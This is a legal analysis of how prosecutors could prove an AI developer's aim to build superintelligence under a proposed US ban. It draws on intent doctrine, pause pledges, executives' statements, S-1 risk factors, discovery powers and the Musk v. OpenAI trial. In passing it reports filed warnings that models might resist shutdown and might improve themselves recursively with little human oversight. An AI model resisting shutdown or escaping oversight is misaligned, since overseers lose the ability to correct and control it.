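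Investigators can apply Klass's distinction by looking at an AI company's plans. If the company really regards safety as an open question, it should have planned for the safety work failing, for instance by deciding what to do with its data centres and with contracts that depend on the next model. If it bases every budget and schedule on the safety work succeeding, the condition is in the background and the company simply intends to build superintelligence.

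The philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues in *Attempts* (2010) that a person attempts a crime when his intention commits him to every element of it and would guide what he does. On this view, a company's safety condition matters if it changes what the company is committed to doing. A company that would abandon any unsafe design may still be fully committed to building superintelligence, though not to building an unsafe one.

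The Code's rule applies however unlikely the condition is to come true. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticised it for equating conditional purposes with unconditional ones. A company that expects to establish safety within two years seems much closer to building superintelligence than one that expects to need a century, yet both have the purpose under section 2.02(6). A drafter could deal with the second company by requiring a substantial step towards the result, as attempt law already does.

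Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler's *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* (1997) also discusses conditions that are not part of the person's plan. Someone may set out to steal with no reservations but give up on finding no money. The article calls this an externally conditional purpose and notes that the law assumes it is enough for crimes of preparation, such as attempt, since most states and the Code let people renounce those crimes, which would make no sense if the original purpose weren't already criminal. So a company that has never thought about stopping, but would stop if a test result was alarming, has the forbidden purpose until that happens.

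A company that suspends work until it can make superintelligence safe would not have the defence of renunciation. Under the Code, that defence covers a person who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempt, but not one who has only decided to wait for a better time, as this company has.

### Who decides whether it is safe

A safety condition means little if the company alone decides whether it has been met, because the company can lower its standard when waiting becomes expensive. The condition means more if an outsider, such as a regulator or a panel of scientists, must decide, and investigators can then check whether the company has ever asked that outsider for a decision.

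A company might go further and say it hasn't decided whether to build superintelligence and is only keeping the option open. This may be a better defence than the safety condition, because a person who hasn't made up his mind has no conscious object, and companies do spend heavily on options they never use. Drafters who want to cover undecided companies would do better to require only recklessness.

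It may be impossible to find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building one. If so, a company that says "we will build it only if it is safe" really means "we will build it and keep it only if it is safe", and its intention to build is unconditional. The company could reply that it would establish safety first, by theory or by testing weaker models. Researchers disagree about how much tests of weaker models can show about much stronger ones, so a jury would probably hear experts on both sides.

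### Pause commitments as evidence

Several companies have put conditions on their own work in writing, and Sanders's Senate office quotes three of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" and Meta to "stop development" in similar circumstances. The sponsors say their bill holds the companies to these statements. In a trial about purpose, though, the companies would quote the same statements as proof that they never meant to go ahead regardless of the risk.

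The wording of Anthropic's pledge weakens it for that use. "And/or" allowed the company to finish a model and only delay its release, which would be no defense under a ban on development. The pledges also concerned dangerous models in general, most of which would fall well short of superintelligence. They are evidence of how a company treats risk, and a prosecutor or defendant would have to argue from that evidence what the company would do about superintelligence.

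The sponsors also allege that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. If a company's own report found its safeguards inadequate and it started training a larger model a week later, a prosecutor would call its safety condition a sham. The company might answer that the new model was nowhere near superintelligence, or that its researchers needed a stronger model to fix the safeguards. One such episode proves little, but these answers become less believable if the company keeps doing this as its models approach the legal definition of superintelligence. A company that had once abandoned a valuable training run over safety would have better evidence of its sincerity than any written policy.

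In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might end up less safe.

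Whatever the merits of that argument, the new condition, "only if it is safe, unless a rival is close behind", is a much weaker defence. It doesn't remove the harm a ban is meant to prevent, because a rival's progress doesn't make anyone's superintelligence safer. A company that applied this policy to superintelligence could lose the Code's exception even under a ban limited to unsafe systems.

Under *Holloway*, courts look at intent at the moment of the act, so the version of the policy in force when each training run began would matter. A jury could reasonably give less weight to a condition that Anthropic had shown it was willing to rewrite. The revision doesn't prove that the company was insincere in 2023, since companies change their plans when circumstances change.

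## Public missions and investor disclosures as evidence of aim

AI companies have published much more about their plans than about their commitments to pause. Most leading developers have described what they are trying to build, and an investigator can collect those descriptions in an afternoon without a warrant. She then has to work out which of them are evidence of an aim that a ban forbids.

### What developers say they are building

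OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has probably said more about aiming for superintelligence than anyone. Time quoted a January 2025 post in which he said OpenAI was starting to look past AGI and aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. In December, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he expected superintelligent AI to be hugely positive and was "excited to get to work on that".

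OpenAI is more guarded in its formal documents. In 2024, it cut its nonprofit mission statement to one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Read literally, that sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to building AGI, let alone superintelligence.

Journalists interpreted the principles that Altman revised for OpenAI in April 2026 in opposite ways. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI cared less about AGI than it used to, while Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* quoted a passage in which Altman contrasted a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence" with a future in which ordinary people hold the power. He was arguing about who should control superintelligence, and he assumed that somebody would build it. The word "we" can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's policy page *Industrial policy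 for the Intelligence Age* (2026) opens with "As we move toward superintelligence", where "we" could mean the company or everyone alive.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published on 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. A month earlier he had put the company's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. But the product he described was a personal assistant, perhaps running on a pair of glasses, that would help people pursue their goals and be better friends. Meta's lawyers could say that this is a consumer product with an ambitious name. A prosecutor would answer that Zuckerberg also warned that superintelligence could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society", a risk that a personal assistant would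 be unlikely to pose.

In August 2025, Safe Superintelligence's website said the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and no product cycles to distract it. OpenAI and Meta can explain almost any training run by pointing to their customers, but Safe Superintelligence has much less room to argue this because it has publicly said it has no other purpose. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, repeats the claim on its own website. S. 5493 would also forbid funding, so if Sequoia kept investing after a ban, a prosecutor could use that page to show that Sequoia knew what it was paying for.

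Microsoft uses the word "superintelligence" for something that may not be superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. His main example was a medical system that solved 85% of very hard diagnostic cases, against about 20% for doctors. The bill wouldn't count a system that beats people only at diagnosis, because that is a single domain.

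The limits on autonomy wouldn't help Microsoft, since the bill covers obedient superintelligence too. A prosecutor could also cite Suleyman, who defined superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks and promised everyone a companion to help with learning and daily life, which isn't specific to any domain. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft was joining the race for superintelligence, though with some loss of capability.

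Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, came closer to presenting a plan at a company conference in September 2025. He called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal and set out three stages, ending with AI that improves itself and surpasses people. An investigator could compare those stages with Alibaba's research, although Wu was partly describing where he thought the whole field was heading. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the leading platform provider for artificial superintelligence within ten years. SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, so his remarks, like Sequoia's page, would matter most under a ban on funding.

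Some developers avoid the word "superintelligence". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI". Lockwood, an engineer who collects AI predictions on his website, quotes him describing it in 2026 as technologically able to do "most or all jobs". In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That description is closer to the bill's definition than Suleyman's medical system is. Amodei was predicting what AI might become, which is weaker evidence of aim than announcing a goal, but an investigator who only searched for "superintelligence" would find Suleyman's essay and miss his.

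Governments have made searches for the word "superintelligence" even less useful by using it themselves. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors. One of the companies, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. In an invented example, one in five large AI projects aims at superintelligence, and four in five of those use the word. If only one in ten of the other projects uses it, finding the word raises the probability that a project has that aim from 20% to 67%. If official usage spreads and four in ten of the others use it, the probability rises only to 33%.

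### How public statements get into court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own words when the party's opponent offers them. For a company, this includes statements by people it authorised to speak, and by any employee about matters within his job while he held it. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on a personal blog, but he was writing about the company he ran, so prosecutors could almost certainly use it against OpenAI, even though it did the company no harm when he wrote it. English law has a similar rule for admissions by a defendant's agents, which the Criminal Justice Act 2003 preserved.

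A company can't use Rule 801(d)(2) to put its own denials before the jury. But if the prosecution quotes one sentence of an essay, the company can ask the court to admit any other parts that the jury should in fairness see with it. The company can also offer a speaker's statement of what he intended at the time, so a court would probably admit Suleyman's assurance that Microsoft wasn't building superintelligence "at any cost".

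The rule also doesn't make a chief executive's words evidence against every employee. Zuckerberg's letter would be admissible against Meta and Zuckerberg, but a prosecutor would need other evidence to show that a particular engineer shared his aim.

Companies might object that a prosecution built on essays punishes speech. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Todd Mitchell had urged a group to attack a white boy, and Wisconsin increased his sentence because he had chosen the victim by race. Prosecutors proved this partly from what he had said. The justices held unanimously that the First Amendment allows speech as evidence of motive or intent. A year earlier, though, in *Dawson v. Delaware*, the Court had ruled that prosecutors shouldn't have told a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to a white racist prison gang, because they hadn't connected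 his beliefs to anything the jury had to decide.

To prove intent, a prosecutor could use an executive's statement that his company was building superintelligence. If the executive had written only that humanity should build it someday, the prosecutor would have to connect that opinion to the company's work.

Every statement quoted above predates any ban. The US Constitution forbids punishing a company for work that was legal when it was done, but it doesn't stop a jury from hearing what the company said before the ban. The company would probably reply that it gave up the goal when Congress outlawed it, and this might be true. To rebut that claim, the prosecutor would want evidence that the same people carried on with the same plan, or that the company was still advertising the goal a year after the law took effect.

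### Puffery, recruitment and aspiration

A company's lawyers could also argue that this sort of language is puffery, meaning promotional talk so vague that no reasonable customer or investor would rely on it. American courts often dismiss fraud claims on that ground, for instance when a company has praised its own integrity. There is some support for reading AI founders this way. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter fasterplease, took Altman's essay seriously but described it as meant "to inform and also persuade". Axios noted in its report on the bill that some people regard even the warnings of doom as hype for the AI industry.

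The puffery doctrine wouldn't keep such statements out of a trial about purpose, because it concerns how a reasonable listener would take a statement, and the question under a ban is what the speaker wanted. Defence lawyers could still tell the jury that founders exaggerate, which juries know. Altman's record may help them. Lockwood reports that in August 2026 Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he turned out to be wrong, the defence could call it another example of hype. But a company that was trying hard and failing would probably miss its deadline too.

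Recruitment better explains some of the language. Safe Superintelligence's home page and Suleyman's essay both end by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and top researchers, who can choose among employers, may prefer the one with the grandest goal. This explanation is risky for the company because the people who joined to build superintelligence know whether they ended up working on it, and a prosecutor can call them as witnesses.

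The third explanation is that superintelligence is only an aspiration. Tesla's lawyers used this argument in 2022, when customers sued over its self-driving claims, writing that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". The argument makes sense in a fraud case, because it means that Tesla was honestly trying. But under a ban on purposeful development, a company that says it was honestly trying to build superintelligence has conceded its purpose. It would then have to argue that it hadn't started, or that its current work had nothing to do with the goal. Puffery is the safer defence, because the company denies ever having had the goal.

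### What companies have told investors

Companies have more reason to be careful when they talk to investors, since misleading them is illegal. Meta's results announcement of 30 July 2025, released the same day as Zuckerberg's letter, quoted him as excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world. In the January 2026 announcement, he said he looked forward to advancing it that year. Meta files these announcements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, but they are still press releases, and the product they describe is a personal assistant.

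OpenAI has not yet published the disclosures it would make to public investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had delayed the plan and that its president, Brockman, thought the company would be ready in 2027. OpenAI must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has published its IPO filing, but it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it is raising money for much besides AI.

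Anthropic's disclosures give investigators the most material. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, called an S-1, and it published the full version on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the S-1's 335 pages are risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public.

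Risk factors in investor filings are usually poor evidence of purpose, because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and so mention dangers that they think unlikely and want to avoid. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warnings that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity and that models might resist being shut down. It would be unreasonable to read these warnings as statements of the company's goals.

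Risk factors can be strong evidence of recklessness, though, because they show what a company knew. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November to say that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, and said that no current model had reached that level. It also disclosed that it had once noticed a large speed-up in its own research only after it happened.

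Acceleration of that kind would probably count as a precursor characteristic under S. 5493. If the bill were law and Anthropic trained the next model without adequate checks, a prosecutor could use the amendment to prove that its executives were aware of the risk. The disclosure about the missed speed-up might help Anthropic defend its past conduct, since it can't have knowingly done something it hadn't noticed, but it would make missing another speed-up much harder to excuse.

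The business plan in Anthropic's S-1 filing is better evidence of what the company wants. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a prosecutor enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement, such as Casar's proposed "skinny bill", would have a statement of the company's purpose and its commercial motive.

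Anthropic would cite its own amendment, in which it told investors that it doesn't intend to let its model, Claude, design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing its policy to guarantee human control. This would be a good reply to a charge of building AI that improves itself without people, but a weak one to a charge under the precursor clause, because an AI system can greatly accelerate research while humans supervise it.

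Neither passage proves that Anthropic is aiming at superintelligence. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the S-1 on potentially curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. A company could want AI that speeds up its own research solely to cure such diseases, and doing so might or might not require a system that surpasses people in most domains.

An S-1 must also state the principal purposes for which the company will use the money it raises. This is the closest thing in American securities law to a declaration of aim, but investigators usually learn little from it because a company with no specific plan can write "general corporate purposes."

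Pitch decks, the slides that companies show to private investors, tend to be blunter than public statements. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained one in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. An investigator can check the deck's budget and timetable against what happened next. But the slides describe a plan to win a market, which Anthropic could have wanted without wanting superintelligence.

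### Building superintelligence or misleading investors

If a company raises money by telling investors that it is building superintelligence, prosecutors enforcing a ban can use those statements as evidence of intent. If the company argues in court that it never meant them, investors who believed it may sue, and the SEC may investigate whether it defrauded them.

Fraud law supports this argument because it treats a person's intentions as facts that he can lie about. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company issued a prospectus saying they were raising money to improve their buildings and buy horses and vans, when they mainly wanted to pay off debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit, and Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Wharf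 (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001) that a company violated federal securities law by selling an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honour it.

The SEC has also punished companies for false claims about AI, which it calls AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had exaggerated how well its system took orders at drive-through restaurants, where people had to step in on most orders. Private companies aren't exempt either, and in April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI did work mostly done by people in the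 Philippines.

In all of these cases the lie was about what a product already did, and investigators could disprove it by looking at the product. To prove that a company lied about aiming at superintelligence, the SEC would have to show that it wasn't aiming at superintelligence. It would need the same emails, budgets and staff lists that a prosecutor would use to prove the opposite, and they might be just as inconclusive.

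The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also gives public companies some protection when they talk about the future. Investors generally can't sue over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Act counts management's plans and objectives for future products as forward-looking, which seems to include Zuckerberg's remarks about personal superintelligence. It doesn't protect claims about the present, such as that the company's models have already begun to improve themselves.

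This protection doesn't cover IPOs, so Anthropic can't rely on it for its S-1, although courts have a similar doctrine that gives weight to warnings. It also doesn't cover companies that have never had to report to the SEC, such as Safe Superintelligence. It applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't limit the SEC or criminal prosecutors. And because it concerns only liability to investors, it wouldn't stop anyone from using a protected statement as evidence under a ban.

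A company could have said it aimed to build superintelligence without lying to anyone or breaking the ban. It may have meant what it said and dropped the goal when the ban passed, in which case it would have to tell its investors. It may have used "superintelligence" as Suleyman does, for AI that the ban allows. Or it may sincerely aim to build superintelligence in the 2040s but not have started work on it, which isn't development.

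Some companies might also prefer to face the fraud case. S. 5493 could cost a company its authorisation to operate, while Delphia paid less than an AI lab might spend on one researcher. A chief executive would find the choice harder, because criminal securities fraud, like a reckless violation of the bill, carries up to 20 years in prison. A company that won its trial by calling its prospectus hype might also be unable to defend the prospectus as sincere if investors sued, because American judges can block a party from contradicting a position that has already won it a case. The dilemma therefore puts most pressure on companies with many shareholders and an identifiable executive who signed the filing.

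The threat of a fraud suit also makes a company's denial more believable when it is made in a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material misstatement there even if it was an honest mistake, and directors are liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. Anthropic's promise to keep humans in charge therefore deserves more weight in its S-1 than it would on its website.

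### Which statements prove the most

A statement is better evidence of purpose if the speaker had something to lose by lying, if what the speaker described meets the ban's definition of superintelligence, and if the company's ordinary business doesn't explain the statement. By these criteria, the statements would rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. A statement to investors, made after the ban took effect, that the company will spend their money on a system that surpasses people in most domains. No leading developer is known to have made one, and after a ban only a very careless company would.
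2. A description of the company as having a single purpose, like Safe Superintelligence's. It can't point to other products to explain its work. An exaggeration on a website costs less than one in a securities filing, although the company's investors could still sue if it had sold them the same story.
3. A roadmap or pitch deck with stages, budgets or dates, because investigators can check whether the company followed it. Alibaba's has the right goal but few details, and Anthropic's 2023 slides have the details without the goal.
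4. An executive's account of what his own company wants, such as Altman's line about turning OpenAI's aim to superintelligence. He was in a position to know, and he named the goal. But OpenAI's products could explain most of the work, and his words cost him nothing.
5. A risk factor. Under a ban that requires only recklessness, a specific one like Anthropic's November amendment would move to the top of the list, since the company admitted in a legal document that it saw the risk coming.
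6. A prediction that somebody will build superintelligence, or a policy paper about how society should prepare for it. People who dread superintelligence write these too.
7. The word itself, in the name of a team, a product or an agreement with the White House.

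## Obtaining and reading internal documents

An investigator may learn more from the plan for a company's next training run than from its executives' essays about superintelligence, because staff write internal documents mainly to get work done, while executives choose their public words for an audience. But she needs legal power to demand the plan, and the company has several lawful ways to resist. Even after she obtains the documents, they may fit more than one account of what the company intended.

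### Which documents bear on aim

A research roadmap is the obvious place to start, because it lists what a company expects to build and in what order. The later steps usually matter most. A roadmap that ends with AI systems designing their own successors is much harder to explain as ordinary business than one that ends with a cheaper programming assistant.

Companies also define the milestones they are working towards, sometimes in surprising ways. According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that "AGI" in their contract meant a system able to earn OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion in profits. A prosecutor who saw only the words "AGI milestone" might mistake this profit target for a plan to match human reasoning.

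Evaluation targets are the test scores that a company wants its models to reach or stay below. Suppose a company tests whether its models can automate AI research. A memo with an order to stop training at a certain score suggests caution, while a memo with a bonus for reaching the same score suggests that the company wants its models to have that ability.

Memos that allocate a company's chips among its teams are hard to dismiss as talk, since chips given to one team aren't available to another. The reasons managers give for the allocation may be better evidence than the numbers. Board papers show what the directors approved, but lawyers often review them first, so they tend to be a company's most carefully worded documents.

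### Powers to demand documents

If breaking a ban is a crime, federal prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates in secret and can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. Prosecutors don't need evidence of a crime before they start. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company resisting such a subpoena must show there is no reasonable possibility that the documents are relevant. A search warrant requires probable cause but lets agents take the documents before anyone can delete them.

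A grand jury is less useful for stopping a project quickly. Its material is secret, and under *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) government lawyers working on a civil case need a court order to see it. A regulator who wanted a civil order against a training run might have to collect the same documents again.

An investigator could obtain a company's internal documents with a civil investigative demand, which lets an agency require documents, written answers or testimony before it sues anyone. If the company refuses, the agency asks a court to enforce the demand. Courts rarely decline, because *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) allows an agency to investigate just to make sure that a company is obeying the law. But Congress has granted this power statute by statute, for antitrust and for fraud against the government among other things, so a ban on superintelligence would need to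 grant it too.

Inspectors can enter a business without a warrant if its industry is closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI is not one of them, so AI inspectors would probably need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant under a reasonable inspection plan without evidence against the particular company. European competition officials can search offices unannounced and ask staff to explain what they find. For general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on milder powers, which let the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

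Private litigants get documents through discovery, the stage of an American civil suit when each side can demand relevant material from the other and question witnesses under oath. A plaintiff must first have a plausible claim, and a ban would have to give somebody the right to sue. Discovery is also slow. Elon Musk filed his federal suit against OpenAI in August 2024, and the trial began 20 months later. A company could have finished several training runs in that time.

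### Privilege, secrecy and documents held abroad

The strongest barrier is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended a company's privilege to what employees at any level tell its lawyers for that purpose. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a prosecutor can still ask an engineer about a training run he discussed with counsel. Copying a lawyer into an email doesn't protect it if nobody wanted legal advice.

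Attorney-client privilege would normally let a company keep secret its lawyers' advice on whether a planned model would break the ban. It probably wouldn't protect their advice on how to disguise the model, since the privilege doesn't cover advice sought in order to commit a crime. An executive who cites a legal memo in her defense has to disclose it, usually along with other advice on the same subject. Companies have less protection in the European Commission's competition investigations, where the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that the privilege doesn't cover communications with in-house lawyers.

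Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. Judges usually order the company to produce the secret but limit who may see it, though they can refuse a request for more than the case needs. OpenAI says Musk has tried and failed to obtain its source code through litigation. Code is probably less useful than memos for proving purpose, because a company's code may look the same whatever its managers hope to achieve.

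Companies can't refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they are incriminating, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to people. A personal diary is therefore harder to get in a criminal case than a board paper. The privilege doesn't cover what a person wrote voluntarily, but it may let them refuse to hand over a diary if doing so would confirm that it exists and is theirs. Agents with a warrant could still seize it.

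American courts generally expect a company to produce any document it controls, wherever the document is stored. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to comply with American subpoenas, so a developer with American assets can't refuse a subpoena simply by citing Chinese law. A developer with nothing in America could ignore the subpoena. British investigators have less power to obtain documents held abroad. In the *KBR* case (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office's power to demand documents didn't cover material that an American company held abroad.

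### When the evidence is gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic evidence that a party has lost. It applies only if the party should have kept the evidence for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. The rule then provides two levels of remedy.

- If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
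- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. She may also dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party.

Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts would presume that lost evidence was unfavourable to the company that lost it, even if the company was merely negligent. Now even gross negligence isn't enough. A regulator who lacks proof that a company meant to build superintelligence must therefore prove that it meant to hide evidence to get the presumption. That may be easier to prove, because a manager who moves one sensitive project to disappearing messages the day after a regulator's letter arrives has few innocent explanations.

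The rule does little about evidence deleted before a lawsuit is foreseeable. A company that sets its chats to delete themselves after a day generally has no duty to keep them at that stage. Google let staff chats delete themselves even during antitrust litigation, and judges criticised it severely. A ban could require developers to keep records of every large training run, but the committee that wrote Rule 37(e) noted that a separate duty to keep records doesn't necessarily create a duty to keep them for a lawsuit, so the ban would need its own penalty for missing records.

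Rule 37(e) applies only to civil cases. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), a case about the shredding of documents related to the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court said that managers don't ordinarily do wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy on deleting documents, even if the policy exists partly to keep information from the government.

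### The founders' papers in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The fullest public record of an AI company's private thinking comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave $38 million. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and his deputy, Brockman, of secretly turning it into a for-profit business. The two sides disputed whether the founders had meant OpenAI to stay a charity, but not that they aimed to build AGI.

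The evidence of that aim is direct. In February 2016 another founder, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk an email, since released by OpenAI, about the problems standing in the way of "full human level AI". According to OpenAI, the founders began calculating in early 2017 how much computing power AGI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. According to notes from a call that September, Sutskever suggested that the mission was to reduce the risk of human extinction "by building friendly AGI".

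If building AGI had been illegal in 2017, a prosecutor could have used these papers to show the founders' stated goal, list of obstacles and cost estimate. The founders could be frank because building AGI was legal. Even with the papers, the prosecutor couldn't have proved a plan to build superintelligence as S. 5493 defines it, since human-level AI wouldn't exceed people in most domains.

The papers were far less clear about the company's structure. Musk's lawyers relied heavily on the private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, when the founders were considering a B-corp, a for-profit company with a public purpose. OpenAI answered in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts. The table gives both readings, with OpenAI's taken from its *The truth Elon left out* (2026) unless noted.

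| What the 2017 papers say | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wants an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | He insisted that OpenAI remain a charity | He was asking how to turn a nonprofit into a company |
| Brockman: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | The other founders had a secret plan | This was a preference, and Musk and his staff knew of it |
| Brockman: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | He was hiding the plan | He was refusing to make a promise that might prove false |
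| Brockman: "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew that converting without Musk was wrong | He was considering whether to remove Musk from the board (his explanation at trial) |

OpenAI is probably right about the first row, since in the full sentence Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something that might be "B-corp or C-corp". The third row is harder to judge. Brockman went on to write that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He seems to be talking himself out of making a promise, but the line also shows that he thought the change could come within months. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that two months earlier Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, had told Musk by email that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure.

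Both sides also quoted selectively. Musk's filing quoted Brockman's worry that Musk would correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit, but left out the next words, "just without him". Those words help OpenAI because they suggest that Musk had been part of an earlier for-profit plan, but they don't soften the admission about honesty. OpenAI's extract of the same entry has a marked omission in the middle, and the surrounding commentary explains thoughts that Brockman didn't write down.

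For the fourth row, AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* gives the explanation Brockman offered in court. It is plausible, since the founders did discuss removing Musk. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against it because it felt personally wrong. But the entry itself mentions converting to a B-corp without Musk, which is closer to Musk's reading.

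### The 2026 verdict

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to reject the fraud claim without a trial. It argued that nobody had made a false statement that could support the claim, that Musk hadn't justifiably relied on what he was told, and that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers refused in January, citing Zilis's email and Brockman's note, and left the conflicting evidence for a jury.

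In Elon Musk's three-week trial against OpenAI, the jury saw hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. A judge trying a case under a superintelligence ban could hardly keep that debate out, since the jury might have to decide which systems could lead to superintelligence.

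On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). Musk said he did not understand what OpenAI had become until 2023, and OpenAI replied that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge adopted their advisory verdict.

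Musk promised to appeal, but other parts of the case were still open, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending when the judge appointed a mediator in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), written after 10 August, reports that she hadn't ruled on his request for a separate judgment and that he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. An appeal in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, did reach the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

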